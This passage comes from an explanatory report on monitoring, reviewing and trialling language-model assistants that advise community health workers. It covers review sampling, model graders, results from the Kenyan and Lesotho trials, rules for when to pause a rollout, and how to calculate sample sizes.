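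There are three cheaper options: reading a random sample, reading a sample aimed at risky topics, or having another model grade the answers. For the same 14.4 million answers a year, the four compare like this:

| Method | Answers clinicians read per year | Cost per year | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician checks every answer | 14.4 million | $13 million to $132 million | Can stop a bad answer, if the check comes first |
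| Random sample of 290 a month | 3,480 | $32,000 | Shows whether harmful advice is becoming more common |
| Sample of 290 a month on risky topics | 3,480 | $32,000 | Finds more dangerous answers for the same reading time |
| Another model grades every answer | None | About $1.8 million | Sorts answers quickly, with mistakes of its own |

The costs for the two samples use the full $9.17 rate. The last row uses $0.12 per answer, the cost of the most expensive model in a test on Rwandan answers. A smaller model would be cheaper.

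### CataractBot, where experts checked every answer

Full review has worked on a small scale. CataractBot is a WhatsApp chatbot for cataract patients at an eye hospital in Bangalore, and ASHABot later adapted its software. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) covers 24 weeks in which 318 patients and relatives sent the bot 1,992 messages. The bot replied in about nine seconds and labelled its answer as unverified. A doctor then marked the answer as right or sent a correction, and a patient coordinator did the same for questions about scheduling and insurance.

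The seven experts verified 92% of the answers. Their reviews also improved the bot, because a senior surgeon added selected corrections to the documents it searched. Experts marked 66% of answers as accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 85% in the last four.

Verification took an average of 160 minutes, even though the experts received only about 11 answers a day between them. The software also sent about half of the medical questions to a second doctor because the first hadn't responded within three hours. The experts left only 1% of medical questions unverified, but 25% of logistical ones. Many of those were about when a particular patient's surgery was. Answering them didn't reduce the experts' future work, because a correction for one patient didn't apply to others.

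Someone asking what to eat before an operation can wait 160 minutes for a doctor to verify the answer, but a CHW treating a feverish child would have acted on the unverified answer long before then. A doctor's approval also doesn't guarantee consistency. One doctor approved advice that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, while another changed it to two weeks. The bot then gave patients different answers until individual doctors corrected it again, each according to their own preference.

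Reviewing every conversation makes sense for a CHW programme during a pilot, or permanently for a few topics such as medicines for newborns, as long as the CHW waits for the review or has a safe default to follow in the meantime.

### What a random sample can detect

A random sample shows how often the assistant gives harmful advice and whether that rate is changing. As an example, take the 7.8% of Kenyan records in which physicians found a potentially harmful recommendation, and suppose the programme wants to notice a rise to 12%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The number of answers to review is:

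n = [(1.645 × √(0.078 × 0.922) + 0.842 × √(0.12 × 0.88)) ÷ (0.12 − 0.078)]² ≈ 290

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. At $9.17 each, 290 reviews cost about $2,700. Reviewers would expect to find about 23 harmful answers if the rate had not changed and about 35 if it had risen to 12%, and the alarm goes off at 31.

The cost depends heavily on what the programme wants to detect:

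| Change to detect | Answers to review | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice rises from a known 7.8% to 12% | 290 | $2,700 |
| Major concerns double from 2.5% to 5% | 310 | $2,800 |
| A rarer danger doubles from 0.5% to 1% | 1,600 | $14,700 |
| Harmful advice rises from 7.8% to 12%, with both rates estimated from samples | 625 in each period | $5,700 per period |

The last row matters because the Kenyan rate came from clinical officers using a different tool. A CHW programme has to measure its own starting rate, and measuring it with a small sample makes the later comparison less reliable.

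The required sample barely depends on how many answers the assistant gives. A service that gives 20,000 answers a month needs about 290 reviews, as does one that gives 1.2 million, so a large programme needs to review only a tiny share of its answers. But a sample of 290 only measures the service as a whole. To detect the same rise in each of ten districts, the programme would need about 290 reviews from each.

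If each month carries a 5% chance of a false alarm, a programme has a 46% chance of at least one in a year, so a single alarm should usually lead to a second sample. Even if reviewers find no harmful answers in 300, the true rate could still be about 1%. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026), experts checked 59 answers from an Indian chatbot for pregnant women and found no serious safety problems, but the true rate of such problems could have been as high as 6.1%.

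Reviewers can also create an apparent trend by changing their standards. A program can detect this by mixing about 20 answers from earlier months into each new batch without telling the reviewers. If they call more of the old answers harmful than they did originally, they have become stricter, and the assistant may not have changed.

### Why a sample can't protect the patient

If all of Rwanda's CHWs used the assistant and 7.8% of its 1.2 million monthly answers could harm someone, there would be 93,600 potentially harmful answers a month, of which reviewers would read about 23. If the boy with fever had received one of the unread answers, the harm would go unnoticed.

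Even reading 5% of the answers, or 60,000 a month, would leave most of the harmful ones unread. Reviews also usually come after the CHW has acted, so only a safeguard that works during the visit can protect the patient, such as the danger-sign screen, a fixed dosing table or a nurse on the phone.

A reviewer who finds a dangerous answer may still be able to help other patients. The team should search the past two weeks of logs for similar questions, phone the CHWs who received the same advice and ask them to revisit the families. This works only if reviewers read conversations within days and the programme can trace each conversation to a worker.

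### Aiming reviews at risky topics

Reviewers catch a larger number of harmful answers if they focus on conversations where mistakes are most likely to be fatal. Suppose 2% of all answers are harmful, and half of those are in the 10% of conversations about newborns, pregnancy and danger signs. Reviewers would find about six harmful answers if they checked 300 answers at random, but about 30 if they checked 300 from the riskier conversations.

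The software first has to identify risky conversations. Jha and colleagues built a filter that combines fixed rules with a search for messages that resemble known emergencies. On 150 test questions, it caught 78 of the 90 that needed urgent care, counting a few that the chatbot escalated later. It caught 95.6% of immediate emergencies but only 77.8% of questions that needed same-day care. It also flagged nine of the 60 questions that weren't urgent.

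If a programme used such a filter to choose what clinicians read, 13% of the urgent cases would get neither the emergency advice nor the review. These would probably be the vaguely worded ones, where the assistant is also most likely to go wrong. A targeted sample therefore can't replace the random one, which is the only way to find problems nobody thought to look for. The programme also needs to count the two samples separately, because mixing them would make the assistant look more dangerous than it is.

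### Grading answers with another model

In automatic grading, a second language model reads each question and answer and scores the answer against written criteria. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave five models the Rwandan CHWs' questions and the answers that local doctors had already scored. The best grader, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the doctors on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was harsher than the doctors on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight. Combining several models' scores raised the best result only to five of 11.

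Pairs of models agreed on grades more often than pairs of doctors did, with average scores of 0.53 and 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A model paired with a doctor averaged 0.22. So two models may give an answer the same grade only because they miss the same problems. None of the models detected any demographic bias in about 3,000 answers, though the doctors did. Three of the five models favoured long answers much more than the doctors did.

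Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors are an imperfect standard. The doctors strongly favoured answers written by other people, and a model's grades could differ from theirs because the model's are correct. But a programme would still have no proof that the model's cheaper grades are better.

These graders are no longer the newest. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), published in October, two people chose the better of two answers to each of 120 questions. Their agreement with each other was 0.81 on the same scale, while the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.36 to 0.78. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found that agreement with experts was moderate to strong in many settings but varied widely with the task, the criteria and the model.

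**Local languages** make the results harder to predict. In the Rwandan test, most of the graders disagreed more with the doctors in Kinyarwanda. *HealMed* (2026) compared a model's scores with medical experts' on five-point scales. In Thai they differed by at most 0.13 points, but in Japanese the model's scores were up to 1.04 points lower. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) tested health answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Two models gave nearly every answer close to full marks, and their scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with people's. The models missed differences that people noticed, but those people were ordinary chatbot users, so the study doesn't show that the models misjudged the medicine.

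**Missing information** is perhaps the most serious weakness, because an omission can be as dangerous as a wrong dose. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models could pick out incomplete answers for clinicians to read. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read 90% to 92% of all answers. Reading a random 90% would have worked equally well. The strongest grader tested was GPT-5 Mini, so today's best models may do better, but a programme would need to test this on its own answers before relying on them.

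Models do much better with narrow questions. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), three models voted on whether a chatbot had given in to a simulated patient's pressure. Their verdicts on 95 conversations agreed almost perfectly with those of two doctors (0.96 and 0.94). But none of their verdicts used the category for avoiding the question, which one doctor applied to 5% of conversations and the other to 11%. In *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026), a model sorted parts of medical conversations into set categories. Its agreement with people was 0.85 in English, 0.81 in Hindi and 0.80 in Telugu.

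A programme should ask a model questions whose answers a careful clerk could check, rather than whether the assistant's advice was safe. It could ask whether the CHW mentioned a danger sign, whether the assistant told her to refer the patient that day, and whether it named a dose.

The grader also needs the local guidelines. The first version of Jha and colleagues' grader agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked Indian guidelines as wrong and scored fluent claims above an honest "I don't know". Agreement improved substantially after the team gave it the guideline passages and told it to check whether they supported the answer. Using a grader from a different company than the assistant also helps, since some models in the Rwandan test favoured answers from their own family.

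Even a fairly good grader leaves clinicians with many answers to review. Suppose an assistant gives 20,000 answers a month, of which 2% are harmful, and the grader flags 80% of the harmful answers and 10% of the safe ones. Clinicians would have 2,280 flagged answers to read, of which 320 would be harmful, far more than the 46 or so they would find in a random sample of the same size. The grader would miss the other 80 harmful answers.

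### What supervision with data has achieved

Reviewing conversations shows what the assistant wrote. Supervisors see what the CHW did, and health programmes have more experience with improving that.

The best trial took place in Yirimadio, on the edge of Bamako, Mali. Whidden, Kayentao and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Community Health Worker performance by using a personalised feedback dashboard*, randomly assigned 148 paid CHWs to monthly supervision with or without a personal dashboard, a printed page comparing each CHW's work with the best performer's. It showed her number of home visits, how quickly sick children got treatment, and how often she treated them without a protocol error.

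CHWs with the dashboard made about 40 more home visits a month than they would have without it. The share of children they treated without an error rose by 4.6 percentage points more than it did among CHWs without the dashboard, but that difference could have been due to chance. The same supervisors worked with both groups and may have used what they learned from the dashboards to help everyone, which would hide part of the effect.

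Both groups improved by much more than they differed from each other. Average home visits rose from 294 to 522 a month, and error-free treatment rose from 50% to 67%. The supervision was unusually intensive, with eight dedicated supervisors each overseeing 15 to 20 CHWs. Every month, the supervisor visited families without the CHW to ask about her work, then watched her treat patients for at least an hour and discussed it with her in private. But all the CHWs received this supervision, and about half were new to the job, so some of the improvement may have come from experience on the job.

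A programme that adds assistant data to a dashboard should choose the numbers carefully, because the Malian result was clear for the number of visits but uncertain for quality. A chart of questions asked per week might well increase the number of questions without improving care. It would be more useful to show how often the CHW counted a child's breaths, provided a supervisor has watched her do it.

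Evidence on how often supervisors should visit is mixed. Whidden and colleagues cite a study in Madagascar that linked less frequent supervision to worse performance, and one in Kenya where frequency made no difference to how well CHWs followed guidelines. *Community health workers at the dawn of a new era*, a review of supervision, points to practical needs such as transport, checklists and a close relationship with the supervisor. It also reports larger improvements when programmes combined supervision with training, funding and better infrastructure.

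Many programmes already have a suitable checklist. Supervisors in Mali, Malawi and Madagascar use one to observe consultations and review the CHW's registers, according to *Experiences in Improving the Quality of Community-Based Fever Management*. It would take little work to add two or three lines recording whether the CHW used the assistant, whether she followed its advice and whether the advice was right for the patient.

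AI tools for supervisors exist too, but the evidence for them is thin. In Zanzibar, a WhatsApp chatbot in Swahili looks for trends in monthly health data and prepares talking points for the supervisor's meeting with CHWs. D-tree's *The chatbot changing community health supervision in Zanzibar* reports that every supervisor in the pilot felt fully prepared for meetings and that 95% felt more confident answering questions. Both findings are self-reports published by the chatbot's maker. Confidence would also be a problem if the talking points were wrong, because the supervisor would pass the mistake on to every CHW at the meeting.

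### A monitoring plan for 1,000 CHWs

Suppose 1,000 CHWs each ask one question per working day, for a total of about 20,000 questions a month. The plan below is a reasonable starting point, though no trial has tested it as a whole.

| What to track | How | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Danger signs the assistant missed | A nurse reads every conversation that mentions one but didn't open the urgent-referral screen | Daily |
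| Urgent calls nobody answered in time | Phone-line records | Daily |
| Dangerous answers on newborns, pregnancy and doses | Clinicians read about 35 | Weekly |
| Garbled transcripts and "I don't know" replies, by language and district | Software logs | Weekly |
| Overall rate of harmful advice, with major concerns counted separately | Clinicians read 290 random answers | Monthly |
| CHWs who have stopped using the assistant | Software logs, then a phone call to ask why | Monthly |
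| Agreement between the automatic grader and clinicians | Compare their grades on the random sample | Monthly |

Clinicians would read about 440 answers a month. If a second clinician also graded 50 of them to check for disagreement, the total cost would be about $4,500 at the Rwandan doctors' rate. At five minutes per answer, the grading would take about one week of a clinician's time each month, spread out so that no answer waits long. The daily checks also need a nurse's time.

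Calling CHWs who have stopped using the assistant is worthwhile because they may have stopped after it gave them bad advice that they never reported. The reason can also be harmless. One Indian organisation told Hamna and colleagues that its chatbot had failed because health workers preferred to ask colleagues or search the web.

### Finding incidents that workers don't notice

A programme can't rely on workers to report errors, because a CHW who follows wrong advice usually thinks it is right. It needs sources that start with the patient:

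- **Clinics and hospitals.** Staff report every patient who arrives seriously ill after seeing a CHW in the past 14 days. The team then looks up whether she had consulted the assistant and what it advised.
- **Deaths.** A clinician reviews every death within 14 days of a CHW's visit, including deaths at home that village leaders or families report.
- **Calls to families.** In Mali, supervisors phoned two randomly chosen households and one patient per CHW each month to confirm her records. For 1,000 CHWs that would be 3,000 calls, so a programme might call 200 patients instead and ask whether they recovered, what treatment they got and whether anyone told them to go to a clinic.
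- **Drug records.** If CHWs hand out many more courses of malaria treatment than they record positive tests, someone should find out whether the assistant is encouraging it.

These checks require a way to link a patient to a conversation. A visit number is enough, and it keeps names out of the chat. Families should know that the programme may call them and review the advice.

The outcome alone doesn't prove whether the advice was right. Menon and colleagues' protocol therefore has doctors judge each referral decision twice, first on whether it was appropriate given what the CHW knew at the time, and then on whether it was correct given what happened to the patient. An incident review can use the same two steps. If a boy seemed well on Monday and was in hospital on Wednesday, the advice may have been reasonable, but the programme may still want to bring forward the follow-up visit.

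### When to pause

Last Mile Health's *AI in service of community health* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to learn where a programme must pause and revise. That is easier if the team has agreed on the limits before launch, when nobody has a rollout target to protect. It also needs to name in advance who may order the pause. The limits here are suggestions to adapt, not tested standards:

| What happens | What the programme does |
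|---|---|
| One answer cancels or delays an urgent referral, or gives a dangerous dose | Switch off that topic the same day and contact CHWs who received similar advice |
| A patient dies or is seriously harmed after the CHW consulted the assistant | A clinician reviews the case within 24 hours, with that topic off until the review clears the advice |
| The urgent-referral screen fails to open when it should | Switch off the whole assistant until it works |
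| 31 or more of the 290 random answers are harmful | Review another 290 within a week, and stop all treatment advice if the second sample also reaches 31 |
| More than 10% of urgent calls go unanswered in a week | Stop advice on topics that depend on the phone line |
| Reviews fall more than two weeks behind | Add no new CHWs, and after a month limit the assistant to reference questions |
| The model changes without notice | Switch it off until it has passed the local test again |

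The limit of 31 assumes a normal rate of 7.8%, which is only an example. A programme with a lower starting rate needs a lower limit, and one that starts at 7.8% should be trying to reduce that rate. If a pause requires two bad samples, a needless pause will occur in about one month in 400, but a real rise to 12% will produce two bad samples only 64% of the time. A programme whose CHWs have good charts to fall back on loses little by pausing after the first bad sample.

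Any assistant used this much will eventually break the single-answer rule, but breaking it switches off only one topic. If the same topic has to be switched off repeatedly, the assistant probably shouldn't be answering questions about it at all.

Before turning a topic back on, the team should add the failed conversation to its local test, along with several differently worded versions, and run the whole test again, even if the supplier says it has fixed the problem. Clinicians should then read every answer on that topic for the first few hundred questions before going back to reading a sample.

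## Measuring whether patients benefit

An assistant may give good advice without making patients healthier. Most patients may recover anyway, or the CHW may lack the drugs to follow the advice. To find out whether the assistant helps, a programme has to compare patients whose CHWs use it with similar patients whose CHWs don't. Few studies have done this, and many reports of success rely on measures that reveal little about patients' health.

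### Six measures, from weakest to strongest

| Measure | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Workers will probably keep using the assistant | Wrong advice that workers believed |
| Agreement with health workers | The assistant fits current practice | Mistakes that both make |
| Ratings of written answers | The model can answer a clearly written question | Whether the worker would ask that question or follow the answer |
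| Review of notes | The worker recorded a better plan | Signs she never checked, and what she actually did |
| Test results or a second examination | The diagnosis and treatment fitted this patient | Illnesses without a reliable test, and whether the patient recovered |
| Patient outcomes | Patients recovered more often, or fewer died | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

This order assumes that the studies are equally well designed. Patient outcomes measured without a comparison group can be weaker evidence than a careful comparison of test results, as the Zambian malaria programme showed.

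The Kano study would have looked like a success if it had been judged by worker satisfaction or note reviews, but Abaluck and colleagues' on-site physicians and laboratory tests showed little improvement.

Notes are also an incomplete record of what happened. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026), the earlier review of 1,469 Kenyan records, found that clinical officers left their notes unchanged after receiving the advice in 62% of visits. Some of these officers may still have told the patient something different, and some who changed their notes may not have changed the care.

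### Agreement with village health teams in Uganda

*Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, August 2026) reported that the judgements of an AI-assisted system for tracking fevers in four districts closely matched those of village health teams, Uganda's community health workers.

High agreement with CHWs is reassuring if they are usually right, but it can't show that the system improves on them. Suppose CHWs classify 80% of fevers correctly. A system that copied them perfectly would score 100% for agreement and add nothing, while one that was always right would score only 80%.

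Agreement can also be high by chance. If the CHWs and the system each diagnose malaria in 90% of fever cases, they will agree on 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²) even if their judgements are unrelated. The cases where they disagree matter most, so a clinician should examine those patients, along with a sample of the others, to find out which diagnoses were correct.

### Nigerian health workers with and without ChatGPT

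Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, asked 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers in Lagos to answer 15 questions from women about pregnancy, newborns, family planning and sexually transmitted infections. The workers first answered the questions with their usual resources, then answered them again with GPT-3.5, the free version of ChatGPT in March 2024. Three physicians and a nurse rated the 1,080 answers from 1 to 5.

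The answers written with ChatGPT scored higher on all six criteria. CHEWs gained the most, and their median score for completeness rose from 3 to 4. Their median scores for accuracy and safety stayed at 4, although the ratings as a whole shifted upwards. Eight women who used the researchers' health coaching service also compared pairs of answers, and they trusted the CHEWs' ChatGPT-assisted answers more in 70% of comparisons.

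These gains are encouraging because the CHEWs had less training than the others, but they were measured on written answers. No worker examined a patient, and nobody received treatment based on the answers. Most participants typed the question into ChatGPT word for word, and the researchers didn't score ChatGPT's own answers separately, so it isn't clear how much the workers contributed.

The comparison also favoured ChatGPT in two ways. Workers always used it second, after they had already thought about each question. Its answers were also 60% longer, so raters could sometimes have guessed which answers were ChatGPT's. Raters agreed least about safety, the criterion that matters most for a programme with little oversight.

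The CHEWs' answers improved most, but they were also the least likely to dispute what ChatGPT told them, which is a concern. Munnee and colleagues asked workers to rate the statement that they had sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT. The median rating was 1 out of 5 ("strongly disagree") among CHEWs and 2.5 among doctors and nurses.

### The Kenyan randomised trial

The strongest evidence on patient outcomes comes from Agweyu and colleagues' trial at Penda Health's 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult's automatic alerts, generated by GPT-4o (52 officers), or without them (51). Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients, excluding anyone who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral.

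Research assistants who did not know each patient's group phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Physicians from a panel of six, who also did not know the group, then decided whether treatment had failed. A failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a delayed referral or a death.

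The main analysis covered 9,347 patients, leaving out those who couldn't be reached and those who saw more than one clinical officer:

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Correct antibiotic decisions for patients with a high fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
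| Median patient satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with AI Consult as without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). If the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult reduced treatment failure.

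The notes did improve, as they had in Penda's earlier quality-improvement study. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult as without it.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate, 424 as mostly so, 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' decision to follow or ignore the advice was justified in only 284 cases.

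Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Before adjustment, treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (odds ratio about 1.08). After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool. Adjustment can reverse a result when one group has a larger share of patients from clinics where failure is more common.

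Here is an invented example in which the assistant reduces failures by a fifth at both clinics:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 90 of 4,500 (2.0%) |
| With the assistant | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 108 of 4,500 (2.4%) |

Two-thirds of the assistant's patients came from Clinic B, where failures were already more common, and this alone makes the assistant look harmful in the last column. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this bias.

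The Kenyan groups were unevenly split between clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 of 675 patients saw a clinical officer without AI Consult, while at Zimmerman 1,088 of 1,489 patients saw an officer who had it. The researchers randomised clinical officers rather than patients, and each clinic had only a few officers, so large imbalances could arise by chance. Adjusting for the officer also matters, because a few officers with many failures can distort the raw totals.

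The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model, and the paper doesn't give the raw failure rate at each clinic. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each clinic had been estimated separately.

### What the null result leaves open

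The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 ranges from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, and includes no effect. In a related analysis, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI Consult prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The trial results make a very large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

The trial's planners hoped to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. If the true fall was from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Yet if CHWs used an assistant in 1.2 million visits a month, that smaller fall would prevent 6,000 treatment failures a month, and a rise of the same size would cause 6,000 more.

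The evidence on safety is also limited. Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe in their abstract, but warn in the full paper that the trial could not detect rare severe harms. For deaths and hospital stays combined, the interval ranged from 70% lower odds to almost double the odds. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the other. These losses were small, but there were only 196 failures, so a few more among the missing patients could have changed the result.

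Several things could explain why better notes didn't clearly lead to better outcomes. About 98% of patients did well without AI Consult, so there was little room to improve. Penda already audited its care, and 14 days is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure. The software also let clinical officers copy its suggestions into their notes, which could have improved the notes more than the care. The trial found no clear improvement in decisions about antibiotics, malaria drugs, high blood pressure or malnutrition.

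AI Consult seemed to save a little money. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient after adjustment, while running the model cost $0.04. These figures leave out the cost of software, training and support, which would be larger for CHWs who don't yet have an electronic record.

The results make it reasonable for Penda to keep the tool and try to get more from it. They don't show what would happen with CHWs, who have less training and whose sickest patients this trial would have excluded.

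### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose a programme wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ (0.020 − 0.015)² ≈ 10,800

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

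This formula treats every patient as independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The intracluster correlation measures how much of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between clinicians. If it is 0.01 and each clinician sees 90 patients, the trial has to be larger by a factor of:

1 + (90 − 1) × 0.01 = 1.89

That raises the total to about 20,400 patients in each group. The same calculation for other outcomes gives:

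| Change to detect | Patients per group before clustering | Patients per group after clustering | Clinicians in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 | 97 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,400 | 450 |
| Treatment failure falls from 10% to 7.5% | 2,000 | 3,800 | 84 |
| Deaths and hospital stays fall from 0.4% to 0.3% | 54,700 | 103,500 | 2,300 |

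The first row is close to the Kenyan trial's plan. Its researchers decided not to extend the trial because outside advisers said that studying events like those in the last row would need more than 100,000 patients.

As the third row shows, a study needs far fewer patients to detect a one-quarter reduction in failures if it enrolls only those at higher risk, such as young children with fever and fast breathing. The result would apply only to those patients, but they are the ones for whom wrong advice is most dangerous.

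CHWs usually see fewer patients than clinical officers. If each CHW contributed 20 patients instead of 90, clustering would matter less, and the trial in the second row would need about 12,800 patients per group. But it would require recruiting and supervising nearly 1,300 CHWs and training half of them to use the assistant.

### The voice hotline and the missing trial with volunteers

The trial of CHEWA, the voice hotline in Kano and Oyo, should provide evidence from workers more similar to CHWs. It grew out of an earlier Nigerian study in which community health extension workers (CHEWs) did well when they could phone a physician. PATH wants to know whether a language model could fill the physician's role on those calls.

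The plan was for 100 CHEWs to use the hotline for about 3,000 patient encounters, starting on 26 June 2025. Medical experts would read each transcript within the hour. If an answer was unsafe, an expert would phone the CHEW with the correct information, and the team would try to reach the patient to correct the treatment. CHEWs would also rate the service.

This is a responsible way to begin, but PATH's announcement describes no comparison group, and 3,000 encounters are too few to detect a modest change in patient outcomes. Because experts review the answers quickly, the patients' results also won't show what happens when oversight is thin. The most useful figures will be how many unsafe answers the experts found and how many of those the CHEWs had acted on before the follow-up call. Even if the experts found none in 3,000 encounters, the true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high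 as about 0.1%.

As of early December 2026, the trial appears to have no published results, more than 17 months after it began. There also appears to be no published randomised trial of a language-model assistant among volunteer CHWs.

The closest available evidence comes from a trial of an app that follows fixed rules. *Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension* (Gerber, Sanchez-Samaniego and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 villages in rural Lesotho, where CHWs train for six weeks and receive a stipend. In about half the villages, CHWs prescribed blood pressure tablets and adjusted the dose with the app's guidance, while in the rest they referred people to a health facility.

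After a year, 156 of 271 people (58%) in the app villages had their blood pressure under control, compared with 130 of 272 (48%) in the other villages. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.52 (confidence interval 1.01 to 2.29), so the result was barely statistically significant. The trial could be small because the outcome was common. Blood pressure is an indirect measure of patient benefit, but lowering it is known to prevent strokes.

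The app may not have caused most of the improvement. Among people who weren't on treatment at the start, 86% in the app villages had begun it within six months, compared with 29% in the other villages. Home delivery of tablets by a neighbour could explain that difference, however good the software was. Gerber and colleagues' trial shows that CHWs can safely take on a narrow treatment task with support, and that researchers can test this by randomising villages. A sister trial, *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho*, found signs of better blood sugar control but was too small to be conclusive.

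More trials may come from Evidence for AI in Health, a $60 million initiative funded by Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Its first call for proposals, J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) RFP*, covers tools that help frontline workers in Africa and Asia with triage, diagnosis or referral, including in community care.

### A sequence of studies

A programme should start with smaller studies, which can rule out a bad assistant before a trial of 40,000 patients. Each study should answer a question that the previous one could not.

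1. **A silent trial asks whether the model's decisions are better than the CHW's.** Menon and colleagues made the Rwandan trial large enough to detect an improvement of 15 to 20 percentage points in appropriate referrals. A smaller gain might not show up. If the model misses more urgent referrals than the CHWs do, the programme should go no further.
2. **A supervised pilot asks what CHWs do with the advice.** Experts review every answer within the hour, as on the Nigerian hotline, and record what the CHW had already done before they called her. The programme should count that as harm that would have happened without the experts, even if they corrected it in time.
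3. **A small randomised trial asks whether patients get better care.** A nurse who doesn't know which CHWs have the assistant re-examines their patients the same day and checks the diagnosis, treatment and referral.
4. **A randomised rollout asks whether patients get better.** The programme draws lots to decide which areas receive the assistant first, then compares their patients with those in areas still waiting.

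The third study can be fairly small. Suppose half of sick children now get the right treatment and the goal is 60%. CHWs differ a lot in their habits, so the intracluster correlation might be 0.1. With ten children per CHW, the trial would need about 730 children and 73 CHWs in each group. Adding CHWs would help much more than adding children per CHW.

The fourth study costs less than it seems, because most programmes expand in stages anyway. Drawing lots between health centres is better than drawing lots between individual CHWs, who share phones and advice with their neighbours. Randomising by centre increases clustering, so a statistician should recalculate the sample size. Follow-up has to be nearly complete, since a difference of half a percentage point means little if 10% of families can't be traced.

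The waiting areas should have whatever the programme would otherwise provide, such as the fixed algorithm on a phone. Comparing the assistant with nothing would give it credit for benefits that simple rules could have produced. Researchers should also ask CHWs in both groups whether they use a general chatbot. If many in the waiting areas do, the trial will compare two kinds of AI advice, so a small difference between the groups won't mean that AI advice is useless.

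Model updates complicate a year-long trial. Today's models are far more capable than the GPT-4o used in the Kenyan trial, so a repeat might find a larger benefit, but safety doesn't always improve with each version. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026) examined real health conversations in four countries and found that the share of high-risk answers rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The rise may have happened because people asked the newer models riskier questions, not because the models became less safe. The trial should use one version throughout if it can, and otherwise record which version gave each answer.

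### Which results should stop a rollout

Before the randomised rollout begins, the programme should decide how much extra harm it is willing to risk. Suppose it sets the limit at five more treatment failures per 1,000 patients. The 95% interval then determines what to do:

| Difference in failures per 1,000 patients | What it means | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 12 more | The assistant is harming patients | Withdraw it |
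| 4 fewer to 9 more | Harm above the limit is still possible | Add no new areas until more data arrive |
| 2 fewer to 2 more | Any effect is small | Stop, unless it saves money or workers' time |
| 13 fewer to 1 more | Serious harm is unlikely but benefit is unproven | Keep it where it is and run a larger trial |
| 12 to 2 fewer | Patients benefit | Expand to similar workers and patients |

The Kenyan trial is in the fourth row. A programme that got this result with community health workers could keep the assistant running in the trial areas, but it couldn't honestly tell a ministry that the assistant improves health.

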